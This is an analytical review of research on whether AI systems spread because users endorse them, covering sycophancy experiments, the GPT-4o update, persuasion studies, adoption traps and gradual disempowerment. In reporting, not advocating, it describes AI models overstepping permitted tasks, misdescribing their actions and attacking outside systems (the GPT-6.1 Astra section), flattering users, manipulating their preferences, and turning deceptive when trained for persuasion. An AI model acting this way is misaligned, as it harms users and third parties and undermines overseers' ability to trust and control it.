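The experiments are good evidence that people prefer approval to disapproval in the short run. But they had no neutral condition, because readers often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who became more confident may have been right.

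It is harder to say whether the participants would endorse the approving assistant on reflection. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only echoing them. Those who wanted an honest second opinion, and believed they had received one, were mistaken about what they were rating. A direct test would be to tell participants that the assistant had instructions to take their side, and then ask them to rate it again.

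Participants said they would use the assistant again, but the experiments did not track whether they did. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb a trait that increases use, and that training on users' ratings has probably already made models more sycophantic. This is plausible, but their experiments tested how people react to an assistant, not how developers respond to those reactions.

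### How much agreement people reward

Later studies compared sycophancy with milder alternatives and got more mixed results. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, since blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, but it suggests that sycophancy looks less harmful when compared with neutrality than with disapproval.

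Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

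These participants had compared the alternatives, so their choice is closer to reflective endorsement than a rating of one assistant would be. Wanting to feel understood is also a reason a person could endorse. But they lacked information about longer use. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who talked to the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions at the end than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. Someone who learned this might well keep the sycophantic assistant anyway, because the difference is small.

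Adding more sycophancy may win no further approval. Naveed and Fain tested the same language model with four sets of instructions. One kept its default behaviour, one put accuracy before agreement, and the other two made it mildly or strongly sycophantic. They first challenged the model's answers on a test of truthfulness. Under this pressure, its accuracy was 81.9% with the accuracy-first instructions, 59.6% with the default and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic instructions.

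About 200 people then discussed contested policies with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly between versions. With around 50 people per version, each study could have missed a modest difference. The default was also already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so users may have had about as much agreement as they wanted.

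People also seem to dislike flattery when they notice it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) split perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In two studies, people who found a chatbot more obsequious tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it more excited tended to trust it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. These correlations are between people's own ratings, so some people may have found a chatbot obsequious because they already distrusted it.

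Outside the laboratory, users disagree about whether sycophancy is a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of the behaviour in ChatGPT. About 9% raised serious concerns, for example that it validates harmful thoughts, and about 1% reported losing trust. Other users defended it as support, and some compared it to established techniques in psychotherapy. People who discuss a chatbot's manner online are an unusual group, so these percentages don't represent users in general. But the discussions show that some people know about the trait and still want it.

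These results suggest that selection for approval would work against blunt assistants and favour agreement that users take for good judgement, but not that it would make assistants ever more grovelling. Such agreement would be the hardest kind of sycophancy for users to correct by choosing differently.

### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

A single rating can't show whether people keep approving of an assistant as they use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 2,028 adults in the UK. The trial used a distinction from psychology between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while liking it less.

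The researchers changed the behaviour of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. The strength of this pattern determined how far the model sought a relationship with the user, through humour, claims of feelings and personal disclosures. They randomly assigned participants to one of five strengths, from cold and formal (−1) to intensely warm (+1). They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had just one session.

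On a 100-point scale, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the others more so. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would therefore have overestimated the difference in engagement a month later.

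Meanwhile, participants grew more attached. Each week they rated how sad they were that their conversations had ended. These ratings averaged 6 points higher for the warm versions and rose faster over the month. People who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Those who had only one session showed no such effect a month later. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

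Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. Both had risen for 45% of participants and fallen for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers describe as signals of dependency forming. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. When people also talked to the warm version about personal matters, the estimate was one in 11.

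The 23% is not a rate of addiction, because ratings vary from week to week, which would put some people in each group by chance, and because feeling sad when something enjoyable ends is normal. The difference between the randomised groups is modest, but it is better evidence. The trial shows that wanting can grow without matching growth in pleasure, usefulness or wellbeing, so frequent use is weak evidence of endorsement. It doesn't show that people would have rejected the warm versions on reflection, since they still found them somewhat more engaging at the end.

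It is also unclear whether warmth helps an AI system keep its users. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, so people had a reason to come back even if they didn't want to. The only choice that took participants extra time was whether to say goodbye to the model at the end. Overall, 44% did, but participants were on average no more likely to say goodbye to a warm version than to a cold one.

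Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10, and found that scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. In the trial, engagement and attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5 and fell again at 1. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to 0.28, closer to the peak than a model with no added warmth would be. The trend is consistent with developers selecting for what users respond to, but also with developers copying one another or simply thinking that friendly assistants are better. It also counts each released model once, however many people used it.

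Selecting for warmth may also increase sycophancy as a correlated response. When the researchers increased the pattern's strength from −1.5 to +1.5, a somewhat wider range than in their trial, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has given the fullest public account of this process in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

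OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, along with several other changes. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. Its usual evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

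By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added that no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

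The evidence about preference is suggestive but weak. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the test users liked the update or why. We also don't know whether the people who liked it in the test would have complained about it later.

The update spread very widely for those few days because OpenAI replaced the old GPT-4o with the new one, not because ChatGPT's users compared the two and switched. OpenAI based that decision partly on how a small group had reacted to the new version, so that group's reactions could determine what everyone else received.

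The process stopped at inheritance, because OpenAI removed the update within days. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This is roughly what Boudry and Friederich expect developers to do with systems that behave badly. But this version was sycophantic enough for users and OpenAI's staff to notice quickly. A milder version that did equally well in the A/B test might have stayed, and later models might have inherited its sycophancy.

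### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users objected strongly, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style and says some users had become attached to it. OpenAI (2026) says these subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

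These protests are some evidence against the view that users would reject a people-pleasing assistant if they thought about it. The subscribers had used GPT-4o for months, could compare it with its successor, and could have read about its sycophancy in the news. Some of them probably do endorse GPT-4o on reflection. However, they were not defending the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

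Their distress also fits the pattern Kirk and colleagues found, in which people feel sadder about losing an assistant without getting more from it. We can't tell from a protest at the moment of loss whether it reflects a considered preference or this kind of attachment. Asking the same people again after several months with another model would be more informative.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. This is weak evidence that the other 99.9% disliked it, because only paying subscribers had regained access and they had to select it themselves. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is also hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were trying to recreate the model. OpenAI's *Retiring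 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers can still use it through the company's API.

A model can lose its users and still influence its successors. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, through changes to their personality, better support for creative work and more ways to customise ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, so the supporters' preferences influenced a series of models that each last only months.

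The new controls let people set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. Someone who picks a setting in advance has more time to think than someone who clicks a thumbs-up just after a compliment, so the setting is probably better evidence of what they endorse. They may still not know that a warmer assistant could also be more sycophantic. OpenAI's account explains how demand for warmth influenced the later models, but it includes no measurements of whether they also became more sycophantic.

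## When the chooser is not the one affected, or cannot afford to refuse

Someone who stays up late with an AI companion is harmed by her own choices, but many other AI systems mainly affect people who had no part in choosing them. Suppose a property company buys a system that screens applicants for rented flats. A letting agent uses it because her manager tells her to, and it marks a reliable applicant as a bad risk, so the applicant has to look elsewhere. The company's choice is counted in sales figures, and the agent's logins are counted in usage figures even though she didn't choose the system, but the applicant isn't counted in either.

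Suppose 100 people apply to a company for 20 flats, and 90 of them would pay their rent reliably. One screening system approves 85 of the reliable applicants and 3 of the unreliable ones. A stricter system approves 60 reliable applicants and 1 unreliable one. If the company picks tenants at random from those approved, the stricter system cuts the expected number of unreliable tenants from about 0.7 to 0.3. It also turns away 25 more reliable people, which costs the company nothing because it still has three approved applicants for every flat. A well-informed manager with plenty of time to think would pick the stricter system. If every landlord in town did the same, the 30 reliable applicants it rejects might struggle to rent anywhere.

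### Harm that every chooser endorses

In military uses, the people who choose an AI system can be entirely different from the people it harms. Suppose a government laboratory develops a system that selects targets, the army adopts it, and officers use it in a war of conquest. All of them want it to be lethal and would still want that after a month's reflection. Like the lethal AI that Boudry and Friederich imagined, the system is domesticated but not safe. It is also a counterexample to the thesis that selection arguments have content only where choosers would not endorse what spreads.

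Someone might forecast that the army will keep whichever version hits the most targets in a day, so versions that wait for a second confirmation will become rarer. The forecast could be false, for instance if waiting prevents strikes on the army's own troops and commanders care more about that than about speed. People in the invaded country would have good reason to want to know whether it is true. Yet if it comes true, the choosers' endorsement accounts for all of the change, so a regression that separates endorsement from other causes of spread would show no divergence.

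Fraud usually involves choosers who disagree. A gang might download an open model, adapt it to imitate worried grandchildren on the phone, and keep whichever version brings in the most money. The gang endorses the result, but the developer who published the weights probably wouldn't. So whether a study finds a divergence between what spreads and what people endorse depends on whose approval it counts. The victims might spend more time talking to the system than anyone else, so a log of calls could make them look like its most enthusiastic users.

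Boudry blames the harm from AI bred for offensive purposes on the people who breed it. He is right about the cause, and the thesis can survive in a narrower form: selection arguments add something to an account of human aims only where AI spreads in ways that depart from those aims. But the narrower thesis no longer answers a warning about harm, because an invaded country has as much to fear from an army that gets exactly the AI it wants as from one that doesn't.

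One could instead test whether everyone affected would endorse the system. The targeting system and the gang's system would both fail, but so might a translation program that saves a million people money and puts a few hundred translators out of work. Somebody would have to decide which objections count and how much, which is a moral question that a record of people's choices can't settle.

### Adopting because the others do

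Choosers can also end up with a result that none of them wants. Suppose two accountancy firms each make a profit of £1 million a year while their staff check every set of accounts. Each could buy an AI system that prepares accounts with no human check. A firm that adopts it alone works faster and takes business worth £600,000 a year from its rival, but pays £400,000 a year to correct mistakes. If both adopt it, neither takes business from the other, and both still pay to correct their mistakes.

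| | Firm B keeps checking | Firm B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps checking** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 12 |
| **Firm A adopts** | A gets 12, B gets 4 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by adopting whether B keeps checking (12 rather than 10) or also adopts (6 rather than 4). The same is true for B, so both adopt and make 6 each, although each would have made 10 if neither had adopted.

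Whether the firms endorse the system on reflection depends on the alternative. A partner in firm A would approve of adopting it if otherwise only firm B would have it, but would reject it if otherwise neither firm would. Reflective endorsement assumes that nobody is pressuring the chooser, but a rival's offer to her clients is a kind of pressure, so researchers have to specify which comparison they are making. The system's spread looks fully endorsed when the alternative is that only B has it, but looks like a divergence when the alternative is that neither firm does.

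The example generalizes. Let g be the business an adopter takes from a firm that keeps checking, and c what an adopter pays for its own mistakes. Adopting is worth it whenever g is greater than c, whatever the other firm does. If both firms adopt, both end up worse off whenever c is above zero. They are therefore trapped when c is between zero and g, as in the example, where c is 4 and g is 6.

The mistakes may cost clients and lenders another 5 a year that the firms never pay. If courts made the firms pay it, c would rise to 9 and neither firm would adopt. The rule would protect clients and lenders, who have no say in the choice, and also release the firms from the trap. Hendrycks's claim that competition leaves developers little room to choose means that g is larger than c in much of the AI industry. Testing this would require measuring g and c in each market.

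However, a trap for sellers can be good for everyone else. If profits fell from 10 to 6 because AI let both firms cut their fees, clients would gain what the firms lost, which is how markets are supposed to work. A survey in which managers say they adopted AI only because their competitors did is therefore weak evidence of harm, since they would say the same whether or not clients gained.

### A product its users would rather do without

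Economists have measured a trap of this general kind among consumers. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok and Instagram in experiments that gave college students incentives to answer truthfully. The usual measure of a product's value to consumers holds everyone else's use of it fixed. By that measure, both platforms made the students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm that a platform's popularity does to people who don't use it, the effect on welfare turned negative. They conclude that the active users of some products would prefer those products not to exist.

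Both results can hold at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a student's social life is worth 0 to her if nobody has the app. If all her friends have it and she doesn't, her social life is worth −8 because she misses their plans. If she joins them, it is worth −3. Leaving would make her 5 worse off, so the app is worth 5 to her by the usual measure. But she would be 3 better off if it had never existed. In a 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues mention luxury brands as another case, since not owning them can mark a person as low-status.

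Like the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this student uses the app because she prefers that to staying away. She isn't impulsive, badly informed or deceived, but staying away is so unpleasant only because other people use the app. Her choice shows which of two situations she prefers, after her friends' choices have already made both worse.

The result may not apply directly to AI assistants, because a summary of a long document is just as useful to someone whose friends have no assistant. The parallel is closer where people compete for a fixed number of places. If most applicants for a job use AI to send out hundreds of polished letters, an applicant who writes her own may have to do the same to be noticed, and no more people get hired. Researchers could ask her how much she would need to be paid to give up the assistant for a month, first if other applicants kept theirs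 and then if they all gave theirs up. If she would need payment in the first case but would pay to bring about the second, she would be in the same trap as the students.

### Training models to win over an audience

The two-firm table assumes that the version that wins business also makes more mistakes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether something like this happens when developers train language models to win people over. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They told the models to stay truthful.

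For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another language model played twenty people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and each picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's favourite. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments. They then had trained and untrained models compete on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content.

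The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | Problem checked | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
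| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. In one post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from 78 to 80. But training made Llama's social media posts both more popular and more accurate, so a model can sometimes win an audience without making things up.

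Some of the increases are also too small to rely on. Three GPT-4o checks of the untrained Llama's sales pitches flagged misrepresentation in 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5% of them. That spread is wider than the difference between the untrained and trained models. In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in Llama's sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

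They repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, income and similar details instead of a life story. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% and populist rhetoric in elections by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 6%. The finding about exaggerated marketing is therefore more robust than the one about false news, at least when the readers are language models.

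El and Zou tested one result on real people. Participants compared product descriptions written by the trained and untrained Llama, and in 520 of 925 cases (56%) they said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy. Real people therefore shared the simulated audience's preference, at least for sales. The test didn't measure whether training on real people's choices would make a model less truthful. As El and Zou point out, real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise a made-up claim. The simulated customers also never received a product, so they couldn't return a watch whose case turned out to be plastic, as a real customer can.

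A seller who used such a model might fully endorse it, but a buyer misled about silicone would not endorse her purchase once she knew. In an election, false statements also harm people who voted for the other side. The experiment included no rival firms deciding whether to adopt the trained model, so it offers evidence about what winning versions may be like, but not about whether competitors would have to copy them.

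### From firms to whole societies

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the adoption trap to economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because the systems depend on people. Consumers can steer what businesses produce because they have money to spend, and they have money mainly because businesses need their work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%.

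If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for nearly all human work, Kulveit and colleagues expect this link to weaken. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose to rivals that let AI systems make more decisions. States would face the same pressure from each other, especially in defence. Individuals would find it ever harder to take part in a culture that ran largely through AI. Each adopter would be responding to an advantage it could already see, so this could happen without anyone plotting against humanity or any AI system seeking power.

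The argument also weakens the idea that people get the AI they choose, because a market gives more weight to people with more money. A worker who loses her wages to an AI system loses most of her influence over which systems succeed next. Even if every purchase reflected the buyer's considered wishes, the buyers would be a shrinking group.

A court could release the two accountancy firms by making them pay for their mistakes, and one would expect governments to step in similarly. Kulveit and colleagues think this remedy could itself create a problem. If a state supported its citizens from taxes on AI profits, the citizens would depend on the state, but the state would no longer depend on their work or their taxes. The researchers compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people. This differs from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because adopting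 AI would weaken the institutions that might have helped everyone escape.

All of this depends on AI replacing human labour across almost the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues offer mechanisms and historical comparisons, but they don't measure how far that replacement has gone. They call for ways to measure it, such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People in it see their influence shrink but don't organise against it. In reality, he says, disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked resistance, from the Luddites who attacked power looms in 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck for limits on AI in 2023. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than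 weavers were. He also expects countries to respond differently, with the European Union, for example, cushioning job losses more than the United States does.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They think people might not manage it, because companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and because AI would make surveillance and policing more effective. Jedlička's better objection is that they treat this outcome as the default without examining how such conflicts have gone in the past. But his own examples are mixed. Machine-breaking did not get rid of the looms, and he grants that its direct effects were often short-lived.

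A country that limits AI gives other countries an example to follow, but if it falls behind economically or militarily, it also gives them a reason not to limit AI themselves. Resistance can break an adoption trap when it raises the cost of adopting for everyone at once, as an industry-wide strike can. A boycott of one firm may just send business to its rivals.

### What happened with aircraft and reactors

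In reply to the general worry about competition, Boudry and Friederich point to two technologies that became safer under it. Airlines compete for passengers, who care a great deal about safety, so airlines advertise their safety records and investigate every accident. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. National and international regulation and engineers' growing knowledge also made flying safer.

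Early critics of nuclear energy predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Boudry and Friederich say the opposite happened, and that nuclear power now has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy of any source, even counting accidents. Some analysts think its safety rules have become excessive.

Both cases refute the claim that competition must make a dangerous technology more dangerous. They also suggest the conditions under which it won't. An airline passenger buys the ticket and would die in a crash, so she punishes unsafe airlines directly through her choices. People who live near a reactor may not buy its electricity, and those who do can't tell from the electricity how safe the reactor is. Their safety depends much more on regulators. Boudry and Friederich accept this condition, saying that competition does not necessarily erode safety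 provided that consumer preferences, strict regulation and liability laws set the terms of competition. A rejected flat-hunter is more like the reactor's neighbour than the airline passenger.

They concede two differences that may make AI harder to regulate. First, AI has a wide range of uses and could do serious harm in many ways that nobody has listed in advance, whereas reactor safety rules can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. Second, AI developers often can't predict or explain what their systems do, whereas engineers understand why an aircraft flies.

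Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference will make AI selfish. They argue that a system with many uses will face many tests and rules, and that breeders usually didn't understand the inner workings of what they bred either. They mention that potato varieties often turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. This example supports their claim that breeders can guide selection without understanding the biology, but it also shows that people who control every generation can still produce food that poisons those who eat it.

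In a later essay, Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are racing towards better alignment, meaning AI that does what people intend. Models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and Rinehart thinks the pressure to release new models gives companies a strong incentive to improve their alignment tools. His argument is plausible for faults that annoy customers, but it gives less reason to expect improvement in a screening system that wrongly rejects tenants, because the system's customers have no reason to complain.

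### A launch that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a more capable model that it had planned to launch in October, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and didn't always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and that major developers rarely shelve a model on safety grounds.

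The fault may be a side effect of persistence, which customers want. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions. The new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. If persistence and overstepping tend to rise together, a developer who selects for persistence will get more overstepping as a correlated response unless it also tests for overstepping, as OpenAI did.

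OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch counts against any claim that competition leaves developers no choice at all. It had earlier released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. But OpenAI also had more to lose this time. In the preceding months, its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face, and one had accessed an Australian health database, as The Free Press Journal notes. Neither Hugging Face nor the database's operator had chosen to be part of OpenAI's work. Scrutiny of those incidents made another failure more damaging to OpenAI, much as the Lockerbie bombing did for airlines with poor security.

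The model OpenAI already had on the market also showed the problem. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. A real attack of that kind would target other companies, whose objections would not appear in OpenAI's sales figures.

A developer that cancels a model's launch stops it from gaining users, but can still build a successor from the weights, data or methods that made the model persistent. Whether the successor also tends to exceed its instructions depends on what the developer changes, and customers who never saw the cancelled model have no say in that.

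## When AI shapes or replaces the chooser

The reduction claim explains the spread of AI systems by what people want. That works only if their wants don't come from the systems they choose, and if people do the choosing. A companion app might gradually change what its user wants from company, until she prefers what the app already offers. A shopping assistant might choose and order a product by itself, so its owner learns which one it picked only when the parcel arrives.

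### Raising approval by changing the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a small example of how a system can win approval by changing the person who gives it. At each step, the system either shows a man called Bob a conspiracy theory or leaves him alone. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self.

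Count leaving Bob alone as 0. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory at every one of n steps, his scores add up to:

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Training that rewards a system for Bob's approval at the time he gives it therefore favours converting him if the training counts at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time have roughly this objective. The conversion can happen even if nobody intends it and the system has no wishes of its own.

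Over ten steps, the result depends heavily on whose scores count:

| Who scores the ten conspiracy theories | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as a believer | +1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by the standards of both Bobs. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the Bob who believes them wants the system to keep showing them, even if he stops believing. Critics of the idea of hidden inner preferences worry that a person may reach no settled view on reflection, but Bob reaches two conflicting views, one before he becomes a believer and one after.

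Bob's case is easier than some because the facts might persuade him to give up a false theory. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied. She may know what fast food does to her and have stopped minding, though the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

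Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve, and find fault with all of them. A rule based only on a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, so that someone who starts as a believer is kept one. It can also push someone whose greatest ambition is to be a poet into becoming one, even though he will dislike the work once he does it. A rule that looks only one step ahead can favour clickbait, which people enjoy at first but which later makes them distrust the service.

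The most cautious rule allows a system to influence a person only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, this leaves the system nothing to do. Training language models on people's ratings resembles a rule that counts only a person's final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

The timing of a survey can therefore decide whether researchers find a divergence. As an illustration, let z measure an assistant's habit of talking users out of their doubts. Let u₀ be how strongly users would endorse the assistant before using it, and suppose each point of z raises their considered endorsement by 0.6 over a year. If spread depends only on endorsement at the end of the year, with a coefficient of 0.5, then:

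w = a + 0.5 · (u₀ + 0.6 · z) = a + 0.5 · u₀ + 0.3 · z

Researchers who survey users after a year will conclude that endorsement accounts for all of the assistant's spread, while those who survey them beforehand will find that the habit adds 0.3 beyond endorsement. Both calculations are correct, and researchers could not choose between them by collecting more data.

### Piano lessons

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that everything changes people's preferences. Children come to like coffee, students come to like difficult novels, and advertisers have always tried to make people want things. Hardly any preferences would count if we excluded those shaped by the thing preferred.

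Carroll and colleagues accept much of this. They note that influence may be the main reason to use a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. They also point out that the same mathematics can look benign in a different story. Bob might score his first piano lesson at −100 and every later one at +100, and most people would be glad that his teacher persisted. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish teaching from manipulation.

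A system isn't harmful merely because it changes what people want. But such changes make "people get the AI they prefer" less reassuring. If users come to prefer whichever AI companion they have been using, as phone owners may with a default assistant, their preference doesn't explain why that companion spread instead of another.

Unlike Bob, the piano pupil usually knows what lessons are for and hopes to become someone who enjoys playing. Researchers could give an app's prospective users similar knowledge by telling them how earlier users had changed after a year, then ask whether they still wanted to begin. Their answers would be useful evidence but couldn't settle every case, since people sometimes refuse an education they would later have valued.

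Schools have to satisfy examiners, inspectors and parents as well as their pupils. A developer who keeps whichever version of an app its users approve of most has no comparable outside check on how the app won that approval.

### How far a conversation can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

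The human persuaders had money at stake. The debaters, who included four world champions, also picked the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. The table shows how much each group shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
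| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

AI models seem to have beaten the debaters mainly by writing more. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

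In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation. This follow-up was not preregistered.

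The experiments show that AI can change what people think and do, but they are only indirect evidence about how people choose between AI systems. Participants didn't decide which assistant to use or whether to keep one, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which conversations with AI led people to make purchases, which is somewhat closer to choosing an assistant. In a direct test, assistants would discuss with subscribers whether to switch to a rival, and researchers would record who had switched six months later.

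The influence faded in participants who had only a few conversations, but a subscriber may talk to her assistant every day and renew the influence before it wears off. These experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. If she asks the assistant whether it is good for her, she will judge it partly on information it supplied, and she may not notice which parts are wrong.

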